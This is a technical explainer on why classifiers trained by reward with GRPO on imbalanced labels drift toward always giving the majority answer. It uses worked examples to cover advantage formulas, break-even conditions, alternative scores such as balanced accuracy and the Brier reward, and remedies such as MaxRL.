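# Constant-answer solutions in classifiers trained by reward on imbalanced tasks

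## What is a constant-output solution, and how is a classifier trained by reward?

A constant-output solution is a trained classifier that gives the same answer to every input, or nearly every input. Suppose a language model is trained to judge mathematical solutions. It reads a question and a proposed solution, then answers True if the solution is correct and False if it is wrong. If 75% of the solutions in the training data are wrong, a model that always answers False is right 75% of the time without reading anything. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) describes a real training run with about this mix, in which the model drifted toward answering False on all inputs.

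In this example, False is the majority class, meaning the more frequent label, and True is the minority class. A label's base rate is the share of items that carry it, so the base rate of False is 75%.

### From input to score

When a classifier is trained by reward, it receives an input, writes some reasoning, and ends with a verdict. A program or another model scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Yang and colleagues' prompt asks for a numbered, step-by-step analysis of the solution and a last line that holds only True or False in a box. A short text-matching routine extracts the boxed word and compares it with the known label. The model gets the reward if the two match, and the analysis above the box is not scored.

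In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers given an input. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy for one input, together with its reasoning if it writes any. In *BinaryPPO*, Pandey and Jin (2026) define the goal for a two-answer task as finding the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the inputs in the data and the answers the policy gives. Each input in the data counts equally in this average, so a class with three times as many inputs as another has three times the weight.

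Supervised fine-tuning, the older and more common method, uses a dataset that pairs each input with the right output. The model learns to give each token of that output a higher probability. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm described below, expresses both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one formula. Supervised fine-tuning gives every piece of text in a fixed dataset a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning uses text the model has just sampled and weights it according to the reward.

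Supervised training on labels alone teaches a model to output a label but gives it no practice in reasoning toward one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* that models fine-tuned this way do not readily produce competitive reasoning on complex text. If the dataset also includes written reasoning for the model to imitate, the model sees only good examples. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), who train models to find security flaws in code, argue in *From SFT to RL* that such a model has no way to learn to tell a sound analysis from a flawed one, which hurts most when the vulnerable and patched versions of a function are nearly identical.

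Teams use reward training mainly because it needs only the label and lets the model learn which of its own attempts at reasoning end in the right verdict. It can also need fewer labels than supervised training. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reward on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised models trained on tens of thousands. Many teams combine reward training with supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on written critiques because the base model tended to repeat the prompt or echo the solution when asked for a judgement.

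It is less clear how much reasoning the model learns. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. The model had become more likely to choose an answer it could already produce. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in content moderation. A classifier with two possible verdicts can produce both from the start, so training can also make it give the same verdict every time. A reward for matching the label permits reasoning but does not require it, and when Liu and colleagues rewarded little besides the final label, the written reasoning shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50.

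### Where such classifiers are used

Solution verifiers help a system choose among several candidate answers to one question. Yang and colleagues' verifier writes 16 critiques of each candidate. The share that end in True is the candidate's score, which sets its weight in a vote. The system declines to answer when the average score for the winning answer falls below a threshold, which they set at 0.20 in their honesty tests. A verifier that always answered False would give every candidate a score of zero. The weighted vote would then become a plain majority vote, and if the threshold were in use, the system would decline every question.

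Content moderation is another use. Liu and colleagues, at Meta, give the model a set of platform rules and an account or post, and ask whether it breaks them. Li and colleagues ask the model whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability. Zhou and colleagues mention detecting harmful text and hallucinations (claims that a model has made up) among the applications of text classification.

### Two sources of reward

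A verifier reward comes from a fixed check. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives the examples of running unit tests on code and checking a multiple-choice answer. Comparing a True or False verdict with a known label is another such check. The term "verifier reward" is a little awkward here because the model being trained in the running example also verifies solutions, but the term refers to the simple text comparison that computes the model's reward.

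A learned reward comes from another trained model, which may be a reward model trained to predict how good an output is or a general language model acting as a judge. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a checker of mathematical proofs trained with a learned reward. A second language model reads each of the checker's rollouts and scores it 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0, giving 0 only to rollouts with the wrong verdict.

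Comparing labels reliably shows whether an answer matches the correct label, but it cannot distinguish a sound argument from a lucky guess. A judge model can assess the argument, though it may misread it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the learned reward signal at best a proxy for what the trainers want. Teams also combine the two sources. Liu and colleagues add four equally weighted rewards, for a correct label, the right format, a suitable length and the quality of the reasoning, and use a judge model or human annotations for the last.

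### From reward to update: GRPO

These algorithms are policy-gradient methods. Lambert reduces all such methods to a product of two things: the direction in which to shift the model's parameters to make a given output more likely, and a number for how good that output was. A positive number makes the output more likely, a negative number makes it less likely, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

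Raw rewards make poor numbers for this purpose because they are noisy, so most methods first subtract a baseline, roughly the reward one would expect on that input anyway. The difference is the advantage. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) obtains its baseline by sampling a group of rollouts for the same input and averaging their rewards. *DeepSeekMath* gives the advantage of rollout *i* as

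A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the classifier samples eight rollouts for one wrong solution, whose label is False. Six answer False and receive a reward of 1, and two answer True and receive 0. The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each False rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each True rollout gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ −1.73. The update makes False somewhat more likely on this input, and it discourages each True rollout more strongly than it reinforces each False one. The advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group.

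*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortcut for computing advantages when rewards are right-or-wrong. A right rollout gets an advantage of √(wrong/right) and a wrong one gets −√(right/wrong), where "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of right and wrong rollouts in the group. With six right and two wrong, these are √(2/6) and −√(6/2), the same values as before. The table applies the rule to other groups of eight. Its last two columns leave out the division by the standard deviation, as the common variant Dr. GRPO does.

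| Right rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | If right, no division | If wrong, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is a zero-advantage group. When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, each reward equals the group average, so the group gives no learning signal, whether the shared verdict was right or wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) lists this among GRPO's known weaknesses.

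The advantage depends only on the counts, so a rollout that found the error in the solution receives the same +0.58 as one that guessed False. Wang and colleagues point out that this matters most when there are few possible answers, because guesses then succeed often. With two answers, an even guess is right half the time. If the model reasons its way to the right verdict in 20% of rollouts and guesses evenly in the rest, it will be right in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of them, and only a third of those successes come from reasoning. Even guessing is a simplification, since a model that already leans toward False will guess right more than half the time on wrong solutions and less than half the time on correct ones.

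The full GRPO objective also clips the update, so that one batch cannot move the policy too far, and subtracts a KL penalty when the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy. Liu and colleagues set this penalty to zero and Yang and colleagues removed it, so it did not hold either model near its starting behaviour. Yang and colleagues also dropped the division by the standard deviation, which puts their run in the table's last two columns.

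### Measuring a classifier on unequal classes

Suppose that a reasonably good model judges 1,000 solutions, of which 250 are correct and 750 wrong.

| | Model says True | Model says False |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is correct | 150 | 100 |
| Solution is wrong | 75 | 675 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (150 + 675)/1,000 = 82.5%. Recall is the share of a class's actual members that the model identifies, which is 150/250 = 60% for True and 675/750 = 90% for False. Precision is the share of the model's verdicts for a class that are right, which is 150/225, or about 67%, for True. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 63% for True. It is low whenever precision or recall is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, here 75%.

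The next table compares this model with two others on the same 1,000 solutions. The second outputs True only 30 times and is correct in 20 of them. The third always outputs False.

| | Good model | Rarely says True | Always says False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Recall for True | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| Recall for False | 90% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Precision for True | 67% | 67% | undefined |
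| F1 for True | 63% | 14% | 0%, by convention |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 53.3% | 50% |

The good model and the constant one differ by only 7.5 points in accuracy but by 25 in balanced accuracy. Any constant answer on two classes has a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it finds all of one class and none of the other. Precision for True does not distinguish the first two models. F1 depends heavily on the class it is computed for. The model that always outputs False has an F1 of 0% for True and about 86% for False, so an F1 score reported without naming the class can hide the failure.

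The third model shows full collapse, meaning it always gives the same answer. Full collapse also occurs in ordinary supervised training. *A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance* (2026) describes it for a model that predicts every employee will be present, so recall goes to 1 for present employees and 0 for absent ones.

The second model shows partial collapse, meaning that it gives one answer far too often. It labels 97% of the solutions False, when only 75% are wrong. There is no agreed threshold for partial collapse, and a high share of one answer does not prove it, since the good model also labels 77.5% of solutions False, close to the base rate. The recalls are more informative. The second model still labels 8% of correct solutions True, but only 1.3% of wrong ones, so its answers retain some information about the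 input. A model that labeled a random 3% of solutions True would have almost the same answer counts, but its balanced accuracy would be about 50%.

Whether a policy's output is constant also depends on how the team picks the answer. A policy that gives False a probability of 90% on every input will still output True in about one in ten sampled rollouts during training. If the team takes the most probable answer at test time, the same policy outputs False for every input.

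## When does one fixed answer earn more than trying to tell the classes apart?

If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the classifier's expected reward is its expected accuracy, as *Planning to Learn* (2026) notes. In the running example, where 75% of the solutions are wrong, a model that always answers False earns 0.75 per solution, and a model that always answers True earns 0.25. Mixing the two answers at random earns less than always answering False. A model that answers True on a random quarter of the solutions matches the base rates, but it earns only 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625.

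A model that reads the solutions may earn more or less than 0.75. If its recall is s for True and t for False, its expected reward is

0.25s + 0.75t

A classifier with 70% recall on both classes earns 0.70, which is less than it would earn by ignoring the solutions and always answering False. With 90% recall on both, it earns 0.90, well above what the constant answer earns.

### The break-even condition

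Compared with always answering False, a model gains each time it answers True on a correct solution and loses each time it answers True on a wrong one. The gains add up to 0.25s and the losses to 0.75(1 − t). Trying to tell the classes apart therefore pays only if

0.25s > 0.75(1 − t), which is the same as s / (1 − t) > 3

The ratio is how often the model says True on correct solutions divided by how often it says True on wrong ones. For the 70% model it is 70/30, or about 2.3, which is too low. For the 90% model it is 90/10, or 9. In terms of precision, the same condition is that more than half of the model's True verdicts must be right.

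The required ratio is always the majority share divided by the minority share. If only 10% of the solutions were correct, the ratio would be 9, and the 90% model would tie with the constant answer. If only 1% were correct, it would be 99, and the 90% model would earn 0.90 while the constant answer earned 0.99. Drummond and Holte conclude in *Severe Class Imbalance* that any single classifier with a non-zero error rate loses to the majority answer once the classes are skewed enough.

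A useful model can be less accurate than a constant answer. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 other items, for an accuracy of 84.7%. Judge B finds 47 and wrongly flags 69, for an accuracy of 89.5%. A judge that never flagged anything would score 91.7%, so either judge would get a higher accuracy reward if it stopped flagging violations. To beat the constant answer, a judge's true positive rate must be more than about 11 times its false positive rate, and the ratios for these two judges are only 5.2 and 7.5.

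Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that adding a fixed amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the best decisions. If a team gives +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, the constant answer earns 0.50 and the 70% model earns 0.40, so the constant answer still earns more. A formatting bonus that both answers can earn equally doesn't affect the comparison either. The comparison does depend on the relative rewards for the two answers, which change when a team reweights the classes or when a verifier can check only one of the answers.

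### How strong the evidence must be

Bayes' rule gives the same condition for a single solution. Before the model reads the solution, the odds that it is correct are 1 to 3. The evidence the model finds multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence occurs among correct solutions than among wrong ones.

Suppose the model substitutes the final answer back into the question and it fits. If correct solutions pass this check four times as often as wrong ones, the odds become 4 to 3, a probability of 57%, and True is the better answer. If they pass only twice as often, the odds become 2 to 3, or 40%. The evidence still points toward True, but the model earns more by answering False. Under an accuracy reward, the model should answer True only when the evidence favours it by more than 3 to 1 at this base rate, or by more than 99 to 1 at a base rate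 of 1%.

Elkan describes this as a probability threshold of 0.5, which any learner that maximises accuracy applies implicitly. He also derives how the probability for a given input should change with the base rate. A solution that is 60% likely to be correct in an evenly balanced dataset is only 33% likely to be correct in the running example. The best verdict therefore switches from True to False, even though the evidence in its text is the same.

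### True optimum or stopping point

If the model never has evidence stronger than 3 to 1, always answering False maximizes the accuracy reward. Drummond and Holte give a small example in which the only thing known about each item is a clue with the value A, B or C. Among 200 positive items, 120 have A, 60 have B and 20 have C. Among 200 negative items, 20 have A, 60 have B and 120 have C, so A is six times as common among positives.

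With 600 negatives and 200 positives, value A covers 120 positives and 60 negatives, so answering "positive" on A raises accuracy from 75% to 82.5%. With 1,200 negatives, A covers 120 of each, and the gain is zero. Beyond that point, the best possible classifier always answers "negative". A better training algorithm could not improve on it, because the clue contains no more information. Provost, in *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, likewise calls labelling everything with the majority class "the intelligent thing to do" for learners that aim for accuracy on heavily skewed data.

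By contrast, for a model that can reach 90% recall on both classes, always answering False earns 0.15 less reward per solution than telling the classes apart. If training ends at that constant answer, the cause is the training process rather than the reward's optimum. The two cases can look identical, since the model answers False to everything in both, but they call for different responses. Better exploration or longer training might help a model that has stopped early. Neither will help when the constant answer is already the best one available, unless the team changes the reward, the data or the information the model receives.

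Overall recall alone does not show whether the constant answer earns more. The 70% model loses to the constant answer if it must act on every verdict, but some of its True verdicts probably rest on stronger evidence than others. If it said True only where the evidence exceeded 3 to 1, it would earn more than the constant answer's 0.75. The model in the earlier table that rarely said True did this and earned 0.76. Partial collapse can therefore also be the best policy for a model that has strong evidence on only a few inputs.

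The earlier model, which reasons successfully 20% of the time and otherwise guesses evenly, earns 0.60. If it could tell when its reasoning had failed and answered False in those cases, it would identify 20% of the correct solutions and all of the wrong ones, and would earn 0.80. This combination of discrimination and a fixed default is the best policy here, and it earns more than either the constant answer or the even guesser.

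The strength of the evidence also depends on the model's skill, which training can change. A model that cannot yet spot an algebra error gets little evidence from a solution that contains one. Always answering False may be its best policy now, even if it could learn a much better one. If another model exceeds the break-even ratio when tested on the same inputs, those inputs contain enough information for a model to do better than the constant answer.

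Even when a better policy exists, it may earn only slightly more than the constant answer. Drummond and Holte calculate the best possible classifier for clues that follow two overlapping normal distributions. In their most favourable case, the classifier removes 80% of the constant answer's errors when the classes are balanced, about half at a skew of 10 to 1, and about a quarter at 50 to 1. At 50 to 1 the constant answer is wrong only about 2% of the time, so removing a quarter of its errors raises accuracy by about half a percentage point.

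### The accuracy paradox

People knew that accuracy misleads on skewed data long before machine learning. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley began issuing twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States, and he claimed an accuracy above 95%. The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that predicting no tornado every time would do better. *Finley's Tornado Predictions* (Halbert, 2021) reproduces the text of his reply. The forecast counts appear in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body.

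| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. His forecasts still contained information, since he forecast a tornado in 55% of the cases where one occurred and in only 2.6% of the others, a ratio of about 21. With tornadoes this rare, he needed a ratio of about 54 to beat the constant forecast on accuracy.

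Researchers now call this the accuracy paradox. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) defines it as a model with no predictive power having higher accuracy than a model with some. In its example from political forecasting, its predictions are 98.8% accurate, while predicting "no event" in every case is 99.8% accurate. The arithmetic is correct in both examples, but accuracy counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, and most people who want tornado warnings would consider a missed tornado worse.

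### What constant answers earn under other scores

A team can change what the constant answer earns by choosing a different score. The table applies several scores to the running example. The Brier reward, explained below, scores a stated probability that the solution is correct. In that row, always False means stating 0% and always True means stating 100%. The 70% and 90% models state the true probability given their verdict.

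| Score | Always False | Always True | Best constant | 70% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| F1 for True | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| F1 for False | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Brier reward | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8125 (always 25%) | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Balanced accuracy removes the majority answer's advantage. The required ratio falls from 3 to 1, so using any evidence that separates the classes at all earns more than giving a constant answer. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing judges because it does not depend on the base rate. Their Judge A scores 0.81 and Judge B 0.75, while a judge that never flags anything scores 0.50.

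However, balanced accuracy does not penalise constant answers relative to blind guessing, which also earns 0.50, so a model with no evidence cannot raise its expected score by answering True more or less often. Balanced accuracy also has a drawback in deployment. If 75% of solutions are still wrong when the team deploys the 70% model, only 44% of its True verdicts will be right. That may be acceptable for a first screening but not for a verifier whose approval is final.

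Under F1 for the True class, always answering False scores 0, but always answering True has a precision of 25% and a recall of 100%, so it scores 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.40. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything positive, whatever the base rate. It also shows that if a model's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold for answering True is half the best achievable F1. For the 70% model, that is about 27%, compared with the 50% threshold that maximises accuracy.

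Using F1 for False as the reward doesn't fix the problem, because the 70% model still earns less than the constant answer. F1 is also awkward as a reward because it is defined over a batch of answers, not for a single verdict. Lipton and colleagues show that the best label for an item can depend on the other items in its batch, even when the item's own probability stays the same.

The Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts, requires the model to state a probability. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and the reward is 1 minus the penalty. A model that always says 25% has an error of 0.75 on the correct solutions and 0.25 on the wrong ones. Its average penalty is

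0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

and its reward is 0.8125. Always saying 0% earns 0.75, because the model takes the full penalty of 1 on a quarter of the solutions. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, states the general result: when the true rate is q, the expected penalty is lowest if the forecaster says q, and it is then q(1 − q).

The Brier reward removes the threshold that makes weak evidence worthless under an accuracy reward. Evidence of 2 to 1 should move the stated probability from 25% to 40%, and that move raises the model's average reward. The 70% model earns less than the constant answer under accuracy, but it earns 0.84 under the Brier reward if it says 44% where it would have answered True and 12.5% where it would have answered False. Weak evidence can also raise the reward in practice. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel,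 Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this reward to a penalty of 0.165 on questions where a constant forecast at the base rate would get about 0.204.

A constant answer remains possible under the Brier reward. For a model with no evidence, saying 25% every time is the best policy, and the 70% model gains only about 0.02 over that answer. A constant answer can also return when the team converts probabilities into verdicts. The 70% model's two outputs, 44% and 12.5%, are both below one half, so a 50% threshold turns them all into False. Provost warns that using the standard threshold unadjusted on skewed data may be a critical mistake. A 25% threshold restores the 70% model's original verdicts, because its stated probabilities still separate the two groups.

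## Why does training reach the fixed answer first, and why does it stay there?

A network can learn how common each label is long before it learns which inputs get which label. Every training example carries information about the base rates, but the signs of a wrong solution may differ from one problem to the next. The clearest evidence for this order comes from supervised learning, where the network usually gets past the phase of giving every input the same output. Reward training pushes the model further, toward choosing one label every time, and the training signal that could end this phase weakens as the model gets closer to doing so.

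### Networks learn the base rates before the inputs

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, tracked networks' outputs in the first stage of training and compared them with the optimal constant solution. This is the single prediction with the lowest average loss for a network that cannot see its input. Under squared error, it is the average of the labels. In the running example, the network would output "75% False, 25% True" for every solution it classifies. That output is a probability rather than a verdict, and the difference matters under reward training.

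Their main task has eight inputs, each with three correct labels arranged in a hierarchy. Each top label applies to four inputs, and each bottom label applies to only one. A network that ignores the input should therefore output the top labels most strongly. Simple linear networks and small image classifiers both did this early in training, when their outputs for all eight inputs rose together before separating later.

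The result is exact for two-layer linear networks. The correlations between inputs and labels split into independent patterns, and the network learns stronger patterns faster. A bias term is a learnable constant that the network adds regardless of the input, so it works like an extra input that always equals 1. This extra input strengthens the pattern that links the average input to the average label. Rubruck and colleagues prove that if the data are symmetric enough, this pattern is the strongest, so the network learns it first. Roughly, the examples must all be positively similar to one another, and each must have the same total similarity to the rest, in both inputs and labels. The result holds even when the bias term starts at zero.

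Features shared across inputs can also cause the constant phase, even in networks without bias terms. Linear networks without bias terms skipped the phase when the inputs were uncorrelated, but image classifiers without them still went through it. Images of digits resemble one another, and what they share acts like a constant input. The phase disappeared when the researchers put each digit class in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes had nothing in common. Prompts to a solution verifier share their instructions and format, so they probably have a large common component too.

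In an experiment close to the running example, the team trained image classifiers on two digits, one twice as frequent as the other. The average output moved to the base rates under both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The team also solved a linear network with two examples, one appearing twice as often, and found that early predictions lean heavily toward the majority.

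People showed a similar pattern. Ten participants spent about an hour a day for three days learning which three plants went with each of eight planets. Early in training, they chose the plants at the top of the hierarchy too often, including for planets where those plants were wrong. A second group of 46 people recruited online learned more slowly but made the same kind of error. The researchers cannot tell whether people have something like a bias term or were responding to similarities among the pictures.

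The constant also remains in the network after training. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move toward the optimal constant solution. In the networks they examined more closely, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker internal features, so the network's built-in constants dominated the output. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the model.

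These studies explain why training reaches a constant answer first, but not why it would stay there. Rubruck and colleagues also trained their networks from random starting weights, whereas a language model begins with features that may already help it judge a solution.

### What a reward does to a model that ignores its input

Consider a classifier that ignores the solution and says False with probability p. Let b be its log-odds of saying False, log(p/(1 − p)). In this classifier, b is the whole of the shared bias, the part of the model's preference that is the same for all inputs. If a share q of the solutions are wrong, the expected reward is

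J = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

A small rise in p changes J by 2q − 1 times as much, and a small rise in b changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The push on b is the product of the two:

(2q − 1) p(1 − p)

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group this is √(p(1 − p)), for correct and wrong solutions alike, so the push becomes

(2q − 1) √(p(1 − p))

When False is the majority label, both expressions are positive for every p between 0 and 1, so both drive p toward 1. On balanced data both are zero, so the base rates don't move p in either direction.

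Cross-entropy rewards the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. Its push on b is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

This push raises p when p is below the base rate q and lowers it when p is above q, so p stops at q. The table gives all three for the running example, where q = 0.75.

| Probability of False | Reward, no division | Reward, with division | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
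| 0.50 | +0.125 | +0.250 | +0.25 |
| 0.75 | +0.094 | +0.217 | 0 |
| 0.99 | +0.005 | +0.050 | −0.24 |

In the earlier group of six False and two True rollouts on a wrong solution, the advantages were +0.58 for each False and −1.73 for each True. With the same eight verdicts on a correct solution, the signs are reversed, so the update from one correct solution exactly cancels the update from one wrong solution. Since there are three wrong solutions for each correct one, the net update is toward False at any value of p.

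Under cross-entropy, each wrong solution pushes b up by 1 − p and each correct one pushes it down by p. At p = 0.99 these pushes are 0.01 and 0.99, so one correct solution outweighs three wrong ones. With three wrong solutions for every correct one, the pushes balance at p = 0.75, which is the optimal constant solution in the supervised studies. Under the accuracy reward, answering False with probability 0.75 earns less than always answering False.

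Training moves toward always answering False with or without dividing by the standard deviation, but the division makes it faster. In the large-group limit, at the same learning rate, going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 takes about 5.5 times as many updates without the division. Yang and colleagues had dropped the division, and their verifier still drifted toward False. With groups of only eight, few groups contain a True rollout at p = 0.99, so the average push falls to about 0.013 with the division and 0.004 without, though it still points toward False.

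### Supervised models can look constant too

A supervised model that has learned only the base rates looks like a reward-trained model with p near 1 if the team looks only at its most likely label.

Heakl, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Dr.LLM*, ran into this problem with small classifiers called routers. Each router sits in front of one layer of a frozen language model and decides whether to skip the layer, execute it once or repeat it. The training labels came from a search over possible settings, which produced 120,956 labels for execute (95.4%), 4,399 for skip and 1,457 for repeat. The system always takes the action with the highest predicted probability. When trained with plain cross-entropy, the routers favoured execute and did very poorly on the two rare actions.

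The team instead used a loss that gives more weight to rare labels and less to examples the router already gets right. The routers then reached 96.8% accuracy. Always answering execute would score 95.4% on the label counts above, or about 90% on the slightly different shares the paper gives elsewhere. The difference is clearer in macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three actions. The routers scored 61%, while always answering execute would score about 33%. In most of their remaining errors, the routers still answered execute.

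The researchers also tried setting the routers' bias terms to match the label frequencies before training, which in effect gave the routers the constant solution from the start. Training was less stable and final accuracy was lower than when the bias terms started at zero.

The two kinds of constant model give the same answers at test time, but one is easier to train further. A model that answers False 75% of the time still answers True in a quarter of its sampled rollouts, so if reward training starts from it, 90% of groups of eight rollouts will contain both answers. A model that answers False 99.9% of the time almost never samples True, so reward training has almost no True answers to reinforce.

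### Why the rare class loses its influence

After the shared bias settles, the model still has to learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Cross-entropy at p = 0.75 provides plenty of signal for this, since each correct solution pushes toward True by 0.75 and each wrong one pushes toward False by 0.25. There are three wrong solutions for each correct one, so these pushes cancel in the shared bias, but they don't cancel in parameters that respond differently to the two kinds of solution. Under the undivided reward at p = 0.99, each solution pushes by only 0.0099.

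*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) describes this difference in general terms. An input's pass rate is the probability that the model answers it correctly. Expected-reward training follows the gradient of the pass rate. Maximum likelihood, which for a classifier is the same as minimising cross-entropy, follows the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate. This divides each input's contribution by its pass rate, so an input that the model gets right 1% of the time receives 100 times the weight it has in expected-reward training.

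For a two-answer classifier, the next table shows how hard one correct solution pushes the log-odds toward True.

| Probability of True on this solution | Expected reward | GRPO, large groups | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

As the model becomes more wrong, the push toward the right answer grows toward 1 under cross-entropy but shrinks under the expected reward, almost in proportion to the probability of the right answer. GRPO falls between the two because it multiplies the expected-reward push by 1/√(pass rate × (1 − pass rate)). This weight is the same for a pass rate of 1% as for one of 99%. So when the model nearly always answers False, GRPO strengthens the signal from correct solutions, which the model usually misjudges, by the same factor as the signal from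 wrong solutions, which it usually judges correctly.

The logarithm of a pass rate a can also be written as a series:

log a = −(1 − a) − (1 − a)²/2 − (1 − a)³/3 − …

Expected-reward training keeps only the first term of the logarithm's series. The omitted terms are almost zero at a = 0.99, but at a = 0.01 the first term is −0.99 and the full logarithm is about −4.6. The omitted terms therefore matter most for inputs the model rarely gets right, which after a collapse are those in the minority class.

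Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL, recovers more of the series from sampled rollouts by dividing the advantage by the mean of the group's rewards instead of their standard deviation. With N rollouts per input, the practical version matches the first N − 1 terms on average. Eight rollouts give an input with a 1% pass rate about 6.8 times its expected-reward weight. The full series would give 100 times, but a group with no right answer provides no signal. Eight rollouts would be enough to stop the input-ignoring classifier in the running example at p near 0.79 instead of 1. Its most likely label would still be False, but it would keep sampling True.

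The researchers tested the difference on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, where cross-entropy training is also possible. They trained the same type of image classifier with cross-entropy, with MaxRL and with a plain policy-gradient method that gave a reward of 1 for the right class. Cross-entropy improved steadily, and MaxRL came close to it as the number of samples per image grew. The plain method made no meaningful progress, even with very many samples. A random guess among 1,000 classes is right only 0.1% of the time, so this test is much harder than the start of a True-or-False task. It is more like the situation of the minority class after the model has nearly stopped predicting that class.

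In language-model experiments, GRPO and a related method drove the pass rates of individual problems toward 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them broadly spread. A constant classifier is the extreme case, with a pass rate of 1 on every majority item and 0 on every minority item.

### When every rollout gives the same answer

The formulas describe the average update, but a GRPO run gets a training signal only from groups that contain both answers, because a group with uniform rewards has zero advantage. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a uniform group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. In a two-answer task, the same formula holds when p is the probability of answering False, because rollouts earn the same reward exactly when they give the same answer. The table shows the chance that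 a group contains both answers.

| Probability of False | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

Suppose 64 of the 256 solutions in a batch are correct. At p = 0.99 with groups of eight, about five of the correct solutions and about 15 of the wrong ones produce mixed groups. At p = 0.999, a correct solution produces a mixed group only about once every two batches. The lone True rollout in that group gets a large advantage of +2.65. However, a lone True rollout on a wrong solution gets −2.65, and this happens three times as often if the model ignores its input.

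In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the squared size of the GRPO update from a group with c right and m wrong rollouts is at most cm/(c + m)² times a measure of how differently the right and wrong rollouts would change the model. For a group of eight rollouts, cm/(c + m)² is 0.25 when they split evenly, 0.11 when they split seven to one, and 0 when all are right or all are wrong.

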